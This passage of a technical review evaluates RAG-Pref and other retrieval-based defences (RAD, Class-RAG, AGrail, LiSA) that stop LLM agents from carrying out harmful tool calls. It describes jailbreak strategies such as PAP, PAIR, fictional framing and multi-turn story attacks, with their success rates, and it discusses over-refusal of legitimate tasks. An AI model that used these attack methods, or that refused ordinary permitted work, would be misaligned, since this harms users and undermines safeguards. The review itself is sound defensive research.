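Across untrained and trained models, RAG-Pref produced an average of 2.8 times as many refusals as plain RAG. On Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, plain RAG led to fewer refusals than no retrieval. Halloran takes this as evidence that contrastive information helps, but whether it is depends on what plain RAG put in the prompt, particularly whether the prompt included any refusals.

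In 2025, the preferred store supplied no refusals to the prompt because Halloran filled it only with harmless requests. The 2026 description puts refusals in that store, but the published algorithm embeds only the responses, so the identical refusals may never have ranked high enough to reach the prompt. The stores may also be unchanged since 2025, despite the new description.

According to the paper, plain RAG did poorly because it retrieved attack examples without refusals beside them, and the model followed those examples. This adds to the confusion, because neither description puts harmful tool calls in the preferred store. The drop in refusals makes most sense if plain RAG retrieved only harmless tasks, as in 2025.

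If so, the comparison shows that a model refuses more attacks when its prompt includes similar attacks marked as things to avoid than when it includes only harmless tasks. That is useful but not surprising. RAG-Pref also differs from plain RAG in having an extra instruction, twice as many examples and a longer prompt. Several controls would show which of these differences matters, and none requires training.

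| Missing control | Contents of the prompt | What a refusal rate as high as RAG-Pref's would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | The nearest attacks, each followed by a refusal | The model does not need to see bad responses |
| Dispreferred examples only | The nearest attacks with harmful tool calls, and the instruction to avoid them | The good examples add little |
| Fixed examples | The same good and bad examples for every request | Searching for similar examples adds little |
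| Swapped headings | RAG-Pref's examples, with the two headings exchanged | The model reacts to the subject of the examples and ignores the labels |

The comparison with fixed examples matters most to a developer, because if four well-chosen examples did as well as retrieved ones, there would be no need for an example store. The refusals-only prompt would add retrieval to the in-context defence of Wei and colleagues. If it matched RAG-Pref, developers could leave harmful tool calls out of the prompt and so remove the risk that a model copies one.

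### Stores and tests from one source

The stored attacks and the test attacks come from the same catalogue, and some may be near-copies of each other. About 90% of the attacks went to training, so if the split was random, a test attack's near-copy has about a 90% chance of being in the store. With two near-copies, the chance that at least one is in the store is about 99%.

Even attacks with no near-copy among the stored examples share a style with them, and an embedding model captures some of that style. A real attacker would not write like GPT-4o following Halloran's instructions, so the search might return less relevant examples.

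The overlap probably helps RAG-Pref more than DPO or SafeDPO, and it does not help OPAD, because OPAD uses none of the training data. The overlap is therefore most likely to have inflated RAG-Pref's lead over OPAD.

Splitting the attacks by date would make the test fairer and more realistic. The store would hold attacks from vulnerabilities recorded up to a certain year, and the test would use later ones. A developer using RAG-Pref would also have to store known attacks and hope they resemble the next one. Having people write some of the test attacks would help too, as would reporting refusal rates by distance from the nearest stored example. If refusals fell steeply with distance, the 95% for Llama-3.1-8B would apply only to attacks much like those in the store.

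### General preference benchmarks

Halloran also tested whether RAG-Pref improves ordinary conversation, using the five post-trained versions of Llama3-8B from his entropy measurements and GPT-4o as judge. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often the judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer, with and without an adjustment for length. MT-Bench scores multi-turn conversations out of 10. The averages below come from the five versions' results in *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs*.

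| Method added | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 20.0% | 6.07 |
| Plain RAG | 18.5% | 23.8% | 6.21 |
| RAG-Pref | 20.4% | 25.7% | 6.27 |
| OPAD | 6.4% | 7.8% | 4.10 |

RAG-Pref has the best average on every measure, though on MT-Bench its lead over plain RAG is less than a tenth of a point. Plain RAG achieves between 58% and 68% of RAG-Pref's gain, so in conversation most of the gain seems to come from the good examples. Halloran's claim that RAG-Pref is the only one of the three methods that improves every model on every measure is very nearly true, but the version trained with SimPO scored 5.84 on MT-Bench both with and without RAG-Pref.

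OPAD's collapse is hard to reconcile with earlier results. Zhu and colleagues tested OPAD on HH-RLHF with two main models. For both, GPT-4 Turbo preferred OPAD's replies to those of the unassisted model, and OPAD did about as well as DPO on one and somewhat better on the other. The most likely reason for the difference is the choice of principle. Zhu and colleagues wrote one for each task, while Halloran applied the harmlessness principle to general questions, most of which have nothing to do with harm. If that is the reason, OPAD amplified caution where it wasn't useful. Halloran also rewrote the code to process several requests at once, and an error there could have caused the collapse.

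If the harmlessness principle damages ordinary answers this badly, OPAD's 59% on Llama-3.2-1B needs checking on harmless file tasks. Some of those refusals may occur because the model has become more likely to refuse any request, harmful or not.

These benchmarks don't test RAG-Pref for false refusals either. They involve no tools, and their questions are not ordinary tasks that resemble attacks. More importantly, the stores held conversational answers from UltraFeedback, so no prompt contained a harmful tool call or an example that might lead the model to refuse a request about passwords. A deployed agent would have such examples in its prompt whenever a harmless request resembled them. Good scores with the UltraFeedback examples are therefore weak evidence about false refusals with attack examples. The relevant test would keep the attack store in place and give the agent legitimate tasks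 that resemble attacks.

### Newer models, a newer training method and replication

The five models in the refusal tests have between one and 14 billion parameters, and the newest date from January 2025. Larger models usually make better use of examples in a prompt, which could make RAG-Pref more effective. But they may also refuse more of these attacks without it, leaving less room for improvement. The results for Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B differ so much that using these five small models to predict how much RAG-Pref would help larger ones would be guesswork.

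The training methods are not the latest either. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two copies of one model, a teacher whose weights stay fixed and a student that they train. The teacher receives a harmful request in plain words, $x$, which it normally refuses. The student receives the same request disguised as a jailbreak, $\tilde{x}$, and writes a response. For each token $y_t$ of that response, the training compares how likely the two copies find it:

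$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gives the first word of a compliant answer a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the log probabilities differ by $\log 20$, or about 3, and training makes that word less likely. Over many responses, the student learns to treat the disguised request as the teacher treats the plain one.

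This suits falsely benign attacks well, because a friendly request and its blunt equivalent would make a natural training pair. Halloran's vulnerability records already describe what each attack does, so the blunt versions would be easy to write. The method also trains on the student's own responses, so it would act on the compliant prose that Halloran's models tended to write, which his DPO pairs did not include.

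Han and colleagues trained models on 100 harmful requests, then attacked each one with another model trained specifically to break it. The defence held on about 99% of requests that were not in the training data. Their comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is unclear, because the fine-tuned models resist 87% of attacks on average according to the abstract, but 87% of attacks succeed according to the introduction. They did not test agents with tools, and the method needs a teacher model that refuses the harmful request when it is put bluntly, which not every small open model does. Halloran did not include this method in his comparison, understandably, since the two papers came out at about the same time. His results therefore compare RAG-Pref only with DPO and SafeDPO as he trained them, and do not show that retrieval beats preference training in general. He also did not test RAG-Pref's refusals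 against an attacker trained specifically to break them.

No independent replication of RAG-Pref seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Halloran wrote the only comment on the Hugging Face page for *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs*. His employer, the US contractor Leidos, funded the research. Another group could start by running all four methods on the harmless test requests from 2025 and logging the examples that plain RAG retrieves. Those runs would give the first false refusal rates for SafeDPO and OPAD on file tasks.

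## What training and retrieval cost in computing

DPO needs hours of training but adds no computation to later responses. RAG-Pref takes seconds to set up, but the model must process the retrieved examples every time it responds. Which method uses less computing overall depends on how many responses an agent gives and how often its developer updates the defence.

### The timing test

*Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs* includes one direct comparison of computing requirements. Halloran timed DPO, RAG-Pref and OPAD on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the largest model he tested, using one Nvidia L40S, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with 48 GB of memory. He used the 4,410 preference pairs to train the model and fill the example stores, then ran the model on the 115 test attacks. Each method, including his rewritten version of OPAD, processed as many responses at once as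 would fit in memory.

| Method | Training or preparation | Time for the test run | Memory per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13.3 hours | 1.4 hours | 1.3 GB |
| RAG-Pref | About 6 seconds | 1.8 hours | 1.7 GB |
| OPAD | None | 5.4 hours | 7.2 GB |

Halloran labels the memory figures "per batch" in one place and "per instance" in another. "Per instance" makes more sense, because every method filled the card's memory.

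The undefended model should take about as long per token as the DPO version, since training changes the model's weights but not its size. RAG-Pref's run took 0.4 hours (29%) longer than DPO's, and OPAD's took 4 hours (286%) longer. The paper's introduction gives slowdowns of 20% and 372%, but the 372% is probably OPAD's total time as a percentage of DPO's, which is not comparable with an increase of 20%. According to the introduction, RAG-Pref also needs about a hundredth of the GPU memory of training, but the reported measurements cover memory only while the model is responding.

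### When retrieval overtakes training

If training takes time $T$ and retrieval adds $\delta$ to each response, retrieval has used as much computing as training after $N$ responses:

$$N = \frac{T}{\delta}$$

Halloran does not state how many responses he collected for each request in the timing test. If he collected ten, as in his refusal tests, the run had 1,150 responses, $\delta$ is 1.25 seconds and $N$ is about 38,000. If he collected one, $\delta$ is 12.5 seconds and $N$ is about 3,800.

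The times themselves suggest 1,150. At 16-bit precision, 14 billion weights occupy about 28 GB of the card's memory. The remaining 20 GB can hold about 15 responses at once, at 1.3 GB each. The card has to read all the weights to add one token to each response, which takes at least 32 milliseconds at its memory speed of 864 GB per second. Each response can therefore grow by at most 31 tokens per second, and ordinary research software might reach half that.

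With 115 responses, the DPO run would have had eight batches of about ten and a half minutes each, enough time for each response to reach 9,000 to 20,000 tokens. With 1,150, it would have had 77 batches of about 65 seconds each, enough for 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The shorter length is much more plausible for a reasoning model's reply to a brief request about files, so 38,000 is probably the right break-even point. Because Halloran rounds the times to a tenth of an hour, the true figure could be between about 31,000 and 51,000. OPAD would break even with DPO after only about 3,800 responses.

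The 13.3 hours of training also depend on the number of updates. Halloran's recipe took about 15,000, whereas *BA-DPO* used 1,000. If each update took the same time, 1,000 would take 53 minutes, and retrieval would take more total time than training after about 2,500 responses. Trying five learning rates with the full recipe would take 66.5 hours and raise the break-even point to about 191,000 responses.

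An agent can reach 38,000 responses in relatively few sessions because the model usually has to respond again after each tool call. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Break the Cache* that research and coding agents routinely make 30 to 50 or more tool calls in one session. If every response needs as much extra computing as in the timing test, 38,000 responses correspond to roughly 760 to 1,270 sessions.

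The break-even point compares only the computation each method uses. DPO hardly changed this model's refusal rate, so a developer would gain little by choosing it to save computation in the long run.

SafeDPO with RAG-Pref, the combination with the highest average refusal rate, requires both training and retrieval. Halloran did not time SafeDPO, but it uses the same pairs as DPO and a similar loss, so training should take about as long. Using both methods seems worthwhile for Llama-3.2-1B but not for the timed model, which gained nothing from adding SafeDPO to RAG-Pref.

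### Why retrieved examples slow a model down

A model responds in two phases, which Lumer and colleagues call prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and calculates two vectors for each token in every layer, a key and a value. During decode, it writes the response one token at a time. Attention compares each new token with the stored keys to determine how much of each value to use. Storing the keys and values avoids recalculating them, but the memory they need grows with the length of the text.

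Retrieved examples therefore add work during prefill and take up memory until the response is finished. This memory use also affects speed, because it limits how many responses the card can generate at once. RAG-Pref uses 1.7 GB per response, so about 11 responses fit into 20 GB, compared with 15 for DPO. It therefore needs about 36% more batches, which could account for most or all of its longer run. OPAD uses 7.2 GB per response, so only two fit.

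The retrieved examples don't seem long enough to explain the extra memory, however. The timed model has 48 layers, and in each layer a token's key and value contain 1,024 numbers each. At two bytes per number, one token needs

$$2 \times 48 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 \approx 197{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 0.2 MB. Four chunks of 256 characters come to about 250 tokens, which would need 0.05 GB. The measured difference is 0.4 GB, eight times as much. The chunks may have been longer than the settings suggest, the responses may have been longer, or the software may have needed extra working memory for other reasons. Halloran reports neither prompt lengths nor response lengths, and RAG-Pref also replaces the system prompt that his other runs used. The extra 0.4 hours is therefore not a clean measurement of the cost of reading four examples.

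### An earlier case for fine-tuning

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) made a strong case for training over demonstrations in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*. They compared demonstrations with methods that train only a small number of weights, such as LoRA. They estimated that $k$ demonstrations multiply the computing for each prediction by about $k+1$, whereas fine-tuning requires additional computing only once, however often the model is used afterward. Their own fine-tuning recipe was also more accurate than demonstrations, even when the models given demonstrations were 16 times larger.

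By Liu and colleagues' estimate, RAG-Pref's four examples should make each request take about five times as much computing, but the test run took only 29% longer. The difference comes from how much the model writes. Liu and colleagues studied tasks such as classification, where the model scores a few possible answers and writes almost nothing, so nearly all the computing goes into the prompt. A reasoning model may write more than 1,000 tokens, so reading four short examples is a small part of the total computing. Retrieval should add proportionally more computing for an agent that responds with a single short tool call.

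Memory is also less of an obstacle than it was. Liu and colleagues calculated that the keys and values for 32 demonstrations of 512 tokens each would take up more than 144 GB in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The same amount of text would need about 3.2 GB in Halloran's 14B model, which has fewer layers and shares keys and values among groups of attention heads. The GPT-3 calculation also assumed that each number takes up twice as much memory.

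Halloran's results on the 14B model support only one of the two claims in the 2022 paper's title. Light fine-tuning would eventually use less computing than retrieval, but it was much less effective, at least with his training recipe.

### Reusing the beginning of a prompt

Liu and colleagues pointed out that a developer can store the keys and values of demonstrations and reuse them for later requests. This works because a token's key and value depend only on that token and the text before it. If a word near the beginning of a prompt changes, the model must therefore recalculate the keys and values of every token after it.

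OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now offer this kind of reuse as prompt caching and charge less for the reused tokens. The beginning of the new prompt has to match a stored one exactly, and the minimum length of the match is usually between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, depending on the model. Providers keep the stored text for five minutes to 24 hours.

Lumer and colleagues measured the savings from prompt caching with a web research agent that had a 10,000-token system prompt. They ran 40 sessions for each model and caching method. For the uncached baseline, they put a unique identifier at the start of the system prompt to prevent caching. Compared with this baseline, caching only the system prompt cut costs by 41% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 81% (GPT-5.2) and the wait for the first token by 6% to 31%.

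RAG-Pref's prompt has almost the same effect as that identifier. Halloran's template puts the retrieved examples directly after two sentences of instruction, so prompts with different examples share only about 30 tokens at the start. If a developer adds a long list of tools and rules below the examples, the provider cannot reuse the computation for that list when a request retrieves different examples.

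It would be better to put the fixed text first and the examples last, since Lumer and colleagues advise putting changing text at the end of the system prompt. Suppose an agent has 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions and 500 tokens of examples, and reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. With the examples last, each request costs as much as 1,500 ordinary input tokens. With the examples first, it costs as much as 10,500, which is seven times as much. The developer would have to test the refusals again after moving the examples, because the surrounding instructions strongly affected demonstrations in the experiments of Wang and colleagues.

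The amount of computing also depends on how often the system retrieves examples. If it searches once, at the start of a session, the same examples stay in the prompt for every tool call, and the provider can reuse its stored processing of them from the second call onwards. If it searches after each new message and puts the results in the system prompt, the provider has to process both the new examples and the conversation that follows them again. However, examples chosen for the first message may not help if the user begins with an ordinary task and later asks for something harmful. Adding new examples at the end of the conversation would preserve the cache, though the older examples would remain in the prompt.

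MCP agents may lose some of these savings anyway, because their list of tools can change during use, which also breaks the match. Fixed examples don't break the match, since they are the same for every request. Halloran did not test whether fixed examples work as well as retrieved ones, but if they do, they would be cheaper to run on a service with prompt caching.

Halloran's timing test does not appear to have cached prompts between requests. With caching, the DPO model's constant system prompt would take much less computing, while RAG-Pref's changing examples would still need processing. The gap between the two methods could therefore be wider in a commercial service than in his test.

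### The cost of changing a defence

A developer who discovers a new attack can add it to the example store immediately. Preparing the whole store took about six seconds, so one more pair should take a small fraction of a second. With DPO, the developer must retrain the model, either from the start or from the latest version.

If the developer repeats Halloran's full training run every week, training takes about 692 hours a year. At 1.25 seconds per response, retrieval would use as much computing after almost two million responses, or about 5,400 a day. Defending an agent that gives fewer responses than that would take less computing with retrieval than with training. With a single training run per year, the threshold would be about 105 responses a day.

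Both methods require testing after a change, but the testing is easier to limit with retrieval. A new example can only affect requests for which it ranks among the nearest $k$. The developer can run the search on every test request before and after the change, which takes little compute, and generate new responses only where the retrieved examples differ. The other prompts are unchanged, so the model's behaviour on them is too. DPO alters weights that the model uses for every request, so any response could change and the developer has to repeat the full set of tests. Mistakes are also simpler to undo with retrieval, because the developer can delete an example that causes false refusals.

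One example store can serve several models, but LoRA weights fit only the model they were trained on. A developer who replaces a model can keep the store but must repeat DPO training on the new model to keep its benefit. Each new model still needs its own refusal tests, because RAG-Pref's effect varied greatly between models.

Different customers, such as a hospital and a software company, can also use the same running model with different stored examples of acceptable file access. Liu and colleagues noted that demonstrations allow requests for different tasks to share a batch, because only the prompts differ. Methods that alter the weights make this harder.

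With closed models, the choice may depend on access rather than cost. A customer who cannot change the weights cannot run DPO unless the provider offers it as a service, and OPAD needs control over the model's token probabilities. RAG-Pref needs only a system prompt. The customer then pays for the extra input tokens, which makes the order of the prompt more important. Halloran tested RAG-Pref's refusals only on open models, so its benefit for closed ones is unknown.

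### Training the effect of a prompt into the weights

Context distillation offers a way to keep the benefit of a prompt without paying for it on every request. A developer trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would have behaved with it. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, use a teacher that sees the extra text and a student that does not. The student writes a response, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. Applied to RAG-Pref, with $z$ standing for the retrieved examples, the quantity to minimise would be

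$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t})\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In this direction, it heavily penalises the student for assigning high probability to tokens that have low probability under the teacher.

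To simplify, treat each response as a single choice between refusing and complying. Suppose the student refuses an attack 16% of the time, and the teacher, which can see the examples, refuses it 64% of the time. The divergence is

$$0.16 \log\frac{0.16}{0.64} + 0.84 \log\frac{0.84}{0.36} \approx 0.49$$

If training raises the student's refusal rate to 50%, the divergence falls to 0.04. It reaches zero when the student also refuses 64% of the time.

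This approach could avoid two suspected weaknesses of Halloran's preference pairs for attacks, which included neither compliant prose nor reasoning. In context distillation, the student trains on responses it writes itself, including any compliant prose. The teacher also provides probabilities for every token, so it would guide a reasoning model's reasoning as well as its final answer.

Ye and colleagues tested their method on mathematics, text-based games and specialised tasks. It was more accurate than the alternatives they tried and did less harm to abilities outside the training tasks. In one application, they trained the effects of optimised system prompts into the model's weights. They also found that small models could learn from larger teachers. Llama-3.2-1B, which made poor use of RAG-Pref's examples, could therefore be a good candidate to learn from Llama-3.1-8B, which made very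 good use of them and has the same token vocabulary.

It is unclear whether the method would work for refusals based on retrieved examples. Unlike a system prompt, RAG-Pref's examples change between requests, so the student would have to learn the combined effect of many different prompts. It would also learn the teacher's mistakes. If the examples made the teacher refuse an administrator's legitimate search for exposed passwords, the student would learn to refuse it too.

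Context distillation also requires training, which retrieval alone avoids. It may take longer than DPO for the same number of requests, because the student must generate new responses and the teacher must process them with the examples in its prompt. Afterwards, the model needs no examples, and its system prompt can stay the same for every request. A developer could use retrieval to respond to new attacks immediately, then train the effect of the retrieved examples into the weights every few months.

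That schedule would give new examples to a model that has already learned from old ones, so the developer would need to test it both with and without the new examples. *When Context Returns* (2026), which concerns making this kind of training more robust, describes a procedure for the test without examples that removes everything inside the system prompt but keeps the markers at its beginning and end. A model that still refuses attacks then cannot be relying on examples in its system prompt.

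## Retrieval for a separate safety check: RAD, AGrail and LiSA

RAG-Pref gives its retrieved examples to the model that answers the user. A developer could instead give them to a checker, a second model that only decides whether a request or an action may go ahead. If the checker allows it, the answering model receives its usual prompt and never sees the examples. The checker uses the request $x$ and the retrieved examples $Z$ to compute a score $s(x, Z)$ for how likely the request is to be harmful, and the system refuses when

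$$s(x, Z) \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. A checker leaves the answering model's own refusal guardrail as it was, but it can still stop the attack, which may be all the developer needs.

### RAD: finding the request under the disguise

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Defense*, introduced RAD, a jailbreak detector with a database of known attacks. RAD uses retrieved attacks to infer the harmful request underlying a new prompt and the strategy that disguises it. Suppose a user asks for a scene in which a fictional fraudster explains his methods to a pupil. A stored attack with the same framing but a different crime could help RAD identify the request for fraud methods and judge it without the story.

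This step should make a checker rely less on surface similarity, since a long disguise can make up most of a request. It would probably help less with falsely benign attacks, because they have little disguise to remove and the checker would still need information about whether the user has permission.

According to the abstract, RAD made two strong jailbreaks, PAP and PAIR, much less effective on StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful questions, while rejecting few harmless requests. PAP surrounds the request with persuasive arguments, and PAIR uses a language model that keeps rewriting the request until the target answers. StrongREJECT tests written answers, so the results do not cover tool calls.

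A developer can add a newly discovered attack strategy to RAD's database without training anything, and can also adjust the balance between safety and usefulness. Yang and colleagues evaluate RAD at a range of settings for this balance. This is fairer than reporting a single setting, because one detector may catch 95% of attacks and another 85% only because the first is set to refuse more.

### Scores, thresholds and new examples

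*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier checker from Meta, retrieves examples in much the same way as RAG-Pref. It keeps safe and unsafe prompts in separate stores and retrieves the two nearest from each by Euclidean distance. Each entry also includes a label and a short explanation, but the search compares only the prompts, so identical refusals cannot distort the ranking as they might in RAG-Pref's stores.

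The checker is a version of Llama-3-8B that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned to classify prompts with such examples in its context. It outputs one token, and the score is the probability that this token is "unsafe". With a score of 0.35, the system refuses the prompt if the threshold $\tau$ is 0.3 and accepts it if $\tau$ is 0.5.

When the scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $C_m$ be the cost of missing an attack and $C_f$ the cost of a false refusal. Refusing is worthwhile when $s\,C_m$ is at least $(1-s)\,C_f$, which gives

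$$\tau = \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If missing an attack is 19 times as bad as a false refusal, the threshold should be 0.05. But false refusals accumulate over an agent's session. If a checker examines every tool call and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, a session with 40 harmless calls has a 33% chance of at least one false refusal, assuming the mistakes are independent.

Chen and colleagues also measured the effect of adding new examples without retraining. They used the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier flags. On I2P++, a collection unlike the training data, the area was 0.229 with the original examples and 0.791 after they added 1,691 new ones.

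This is strong evidence that a checker can use new examples, but the test may have been too easy. The new examples came from the validation portions of I2P++ and a second test collection, so they closely matched the test prompts. Also, all the safe prompts in I2P++ come from captions of ordinary pictures and the unsafe ones come from a different source, so a checker could separate many of them by style.

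Retrieval helped much less where training had already covered the subject. On data like the training set, the version without retrieval also scored 1.000. When Chen and colleagues added typos, extra spaces and similar changes to the prompts, the average area was 0.938 with retrieval and 0.908 without it.

### AGrail: a memory of safety checks

A checker given only the user's request can miss actions that are harmful because of the state of the computer. Renaming a folder is usually harmless, but it can destroy data if another folder already has the new name. In *AGrail*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a checker that examines an agent's actions before they take effect.

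AGrail's memory holds safety checks, grouped by type of action. One check might confirm that nothing already exists at a file's destination. A language model first rewrites the agent's action in general terms, so that details such as file names don't affect the search. AGrail then retrieves the checks for similar actions. One copy of a language model, the Analyzer, adds missing checks and corrects or merges the others. A second copy, the Executor, deletes checks that are redundant or would block legitimate work, and carries out the rest by reasoning or by running code that inspects the computer. If any check fails, AGrail blocks the action. It then saves the checks that the Executor kept to memory.

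Luo and colleagues tested AGrail on Safe-OS, their set of 100 cases for an agent that operates a Linux computer. The sabotage cases are requests to damage the system, some written as jailbreaks. The environment cases look harmless until someone checks the state of the computer, as with the renamed folder. The table also includes 30 harmless web tasks, and all figures are percentages. The first two checkers are general models told to reason about safety but given no memory, and LLaMA-Guard 3 is a safety classifier from Meta.

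| Checker | Harmless computer tasks allowed | Sabotage missed | Environment hazards missed | Harmless web tasks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.0 | 0 | 20 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 7.7 | 15 | 66.7 |
| LLaMA-Guard 3 | 100 | 55.2 | 100 | 100 |
| AGrail with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.6 | 3.8 | 5 | 86.7 |
| AGrail with GPT-4o | 95.6 | 4.0 | 10 | 76.7 |

AGrail's main advantage over the two general models is that it blocks far fewer harmless tasks. The samples are small, though. With 20 environment cases, 5% is a single miss. The 95.6% probably means 22 of 23 tasks, since Luo and colleagues started with 27 and left out those the agent failed to complete.

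These results don't isolate the effect of the memory, because AGrail also has two model roles and code that can inspect the computer. A separate comparison isolates it on Mind2Web-SC, where the task is to judge whether a web agent's action breaks a stated rule, such as one against renting a car without a driving licence. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accuracy was 95.6% without memory, 96.5% with a memory fixed after training, and 99.1% with a memory that kept changing during the test.

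For the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the paper reports two accuracy figures with the changing memory: 84.1% in the main text and 74.1% in the appendix. The lower figure fits the precision and recall reported beside it, if about half the test cases break a rule. Accuracy without memory was 67.9%, so the gain is probably about six percentage points rather than 16. The standard deviation over three runs was about eight points, which makes even the smaller gain uncertain.

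On the full Mind2Web-SC test, GPT-4o was 99.0% accurate with one fixed example and 98.4% accurate with AGrail. Retrieval may add little when a short list of rules determines the right decision.

A memory that starts empty also takes time to become useful. In a test with 80 malicious web pages, AGrail with GPT-4o missed seven attacks (8.8%), all in the first 30 cases, where the miss rate was 23%. A developer could fill the memory with checks before releasing the agent.

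### LiSA: turning user reports into rules

AGrail uses its own models to select which checks to keep. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses reports from people who notice the checker's mistakes. *SafetyMem* (Wang, Ni and colleagues) similarly refines rules using past detection failures.

LiSA starts with a small language model that labels each case "allow" or "refuse". At the end of each day, a stronger model turns the reported mistakes into at most three broad rules. One rule in the paper allows people in confidential jobs to share public information. LiSA also looks for groups of similar cases with different correct labels and writes narrow rules for each label. For example, sharing details with a co-worker may be fine for routine planning but wrong when the details concern a client's insurance.

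A broad rule based on one report could be badly mistaken, so LiSA keeps it out of the checker's prompt until it has enough support. If $s$ cases support a rule and $c$ contradict it, LiSA represents the rule's unknown accuracy $\theta$ by a Beta distribution:

$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(1+s,\; 1+c)$$

LiSA calculates the value that $\theta$ has a 5% chance of falling below, and uses the rule if that value is at least 0.55. With no contradictions, the value is $0.05^{1/(s+1)}$, which is 0.22 after one supporting case, 0.549 after four and 0.607 after five. The rule therefore needs five supporting cases, or about seven if there is one contradiction.

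LiSA's initial count of supporting cases can be weak evidence for a new rule, because it includes every report from the same day whose correct label matches the rule's recommendation, whatever the report is about. If nine reports on nine subjects all concern cases the checker should have allowed, a new permissive rule starts with nine supporting cases and a value of 0.74. It can enter the prompt the next day, even if only one of the reports concerned its subject. Later feedback on the rule itself is better evidence than this initial count.

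Kim and colleagues simulated several days of use on two collections of privacy cases and on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent behaviour. Each checker received corrections for the cases it had got wrong, and its progress was measured on a separate set of cases. They also reversed 10% or 20% of the corrections at random to imitate unreliable users. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over the three collections, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the checker. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "allow" and "refuse".

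| What the checker retrieves | Correct reports | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Safety checks (AGrail) | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Corrected cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| Broad and narrow rules, with the support test (LiSA) | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Raw cases helped, and broad rules helped more when the reports were correct. But with 20% of the reports reversed, broad rules did slightly worse than raw cases, because one wrong rule can affect many decisions. Without its support test, LiSA fell to 0.854. Macro-F1 combines both kinds of mistake in one figure, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from fewer false refusals.

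The simulation assumes that someone reports every mistake. When the checker mistakes an attack for a benign request, the user is the attacker and has no reason to report it, but he does have a reason to complain about correct refusals. Real reports could therefore make the rules more permissive, which random reversals do not test. As a related precaution, the detector in *From static to adaptive* (2025) first holds new samples in a short-term memory that the search cannot reach. A developer could have someone review permissive rules during such a delay.

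LiSA's performance also depends on which model generates its rules. When Kim and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Flash-Lite for rule generation, macro-F1 fell from 0.962 to 0.915. Gemini 3.1 Pro used an average of 427 input tokens and 2,300 output tokens per reported mistake, but this happens between sessions and doesn't delay the agent.

### Giving the checker's report to the answering model

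*Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two placements. Its checker blocks requests it classifies as clearly unsafe. For the others, it puts a short safety report before the request and leaves the response to the answering model. The design has no example store, but a developer could add retrieval to the checker without putting harmful examples in the answering model's prompt.

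One version of the checker classifies the request in a single pass and writes a report of about 28 tokens. The other investigates with several tools and writes about 185 to 320 tokens on average, depending on the model and the test set. On Qwen3-Thinking, an attack that uses citations to sound authoritative succeeded 82% of the time without a defence, 20% with the single-pass checker and 7% with the investigating one. For an attack that builds up a story over several turns, the rates were 100%, 69% and 54%. Blocked requests count as failed attacks in these figures, so the effect of the reports can't be separated from the effect of blocking. All the test requests were attacks, so the rate of false refusals is unknown.

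A mistaken report can also do harm. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a user presented a request about identity theft as educational material. The quick checker labelled it safe, and the answering model praised the project and offered to help. Xu and colleagues do not give the model's reply without the report, so it is unclear whether the label made the model more willing. But a model that treats the report as reliable may well be less cautious after a mistaken "safe" label than with no report.

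### Where to put the examples

A checker's decisions are easier to inspect than RAG-Pref's. The developer can record the retrieved examples, the score and the verdict, then replay thousands of requests at different thresholds without generating any answers. RAG-Pref has no threshold to adjust. Its developer can instead change the wording, the examples or $k$, but each change may affect the answers as well as the refusals.

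A checker also leaves accepted requests unchanged. The agent's prompt contains no harmful tool calls that the agent might copy, and the fixed beginning of the prompt can still be cached. But every check needs another model call, even when the request is harmless. That call can take little compute if the checker outputs one token, as in Class-RAG, while AGrail needs several longer steps. The agent must also wait for the verdict before it runs a tool call.

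The checking model can also fail. If it misses an attack, the answering model has only its own guardrail, without retrieved examples. If the checking model stops working, the developer must choose between blocking everything and letting everything through. Checking the output as well can catch some mistakes. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) compares each request with the three most similar known jailbreaks, then compares the response with stored examples of harmful responses. For an agent, the second check would have to cover tool calls before they run.

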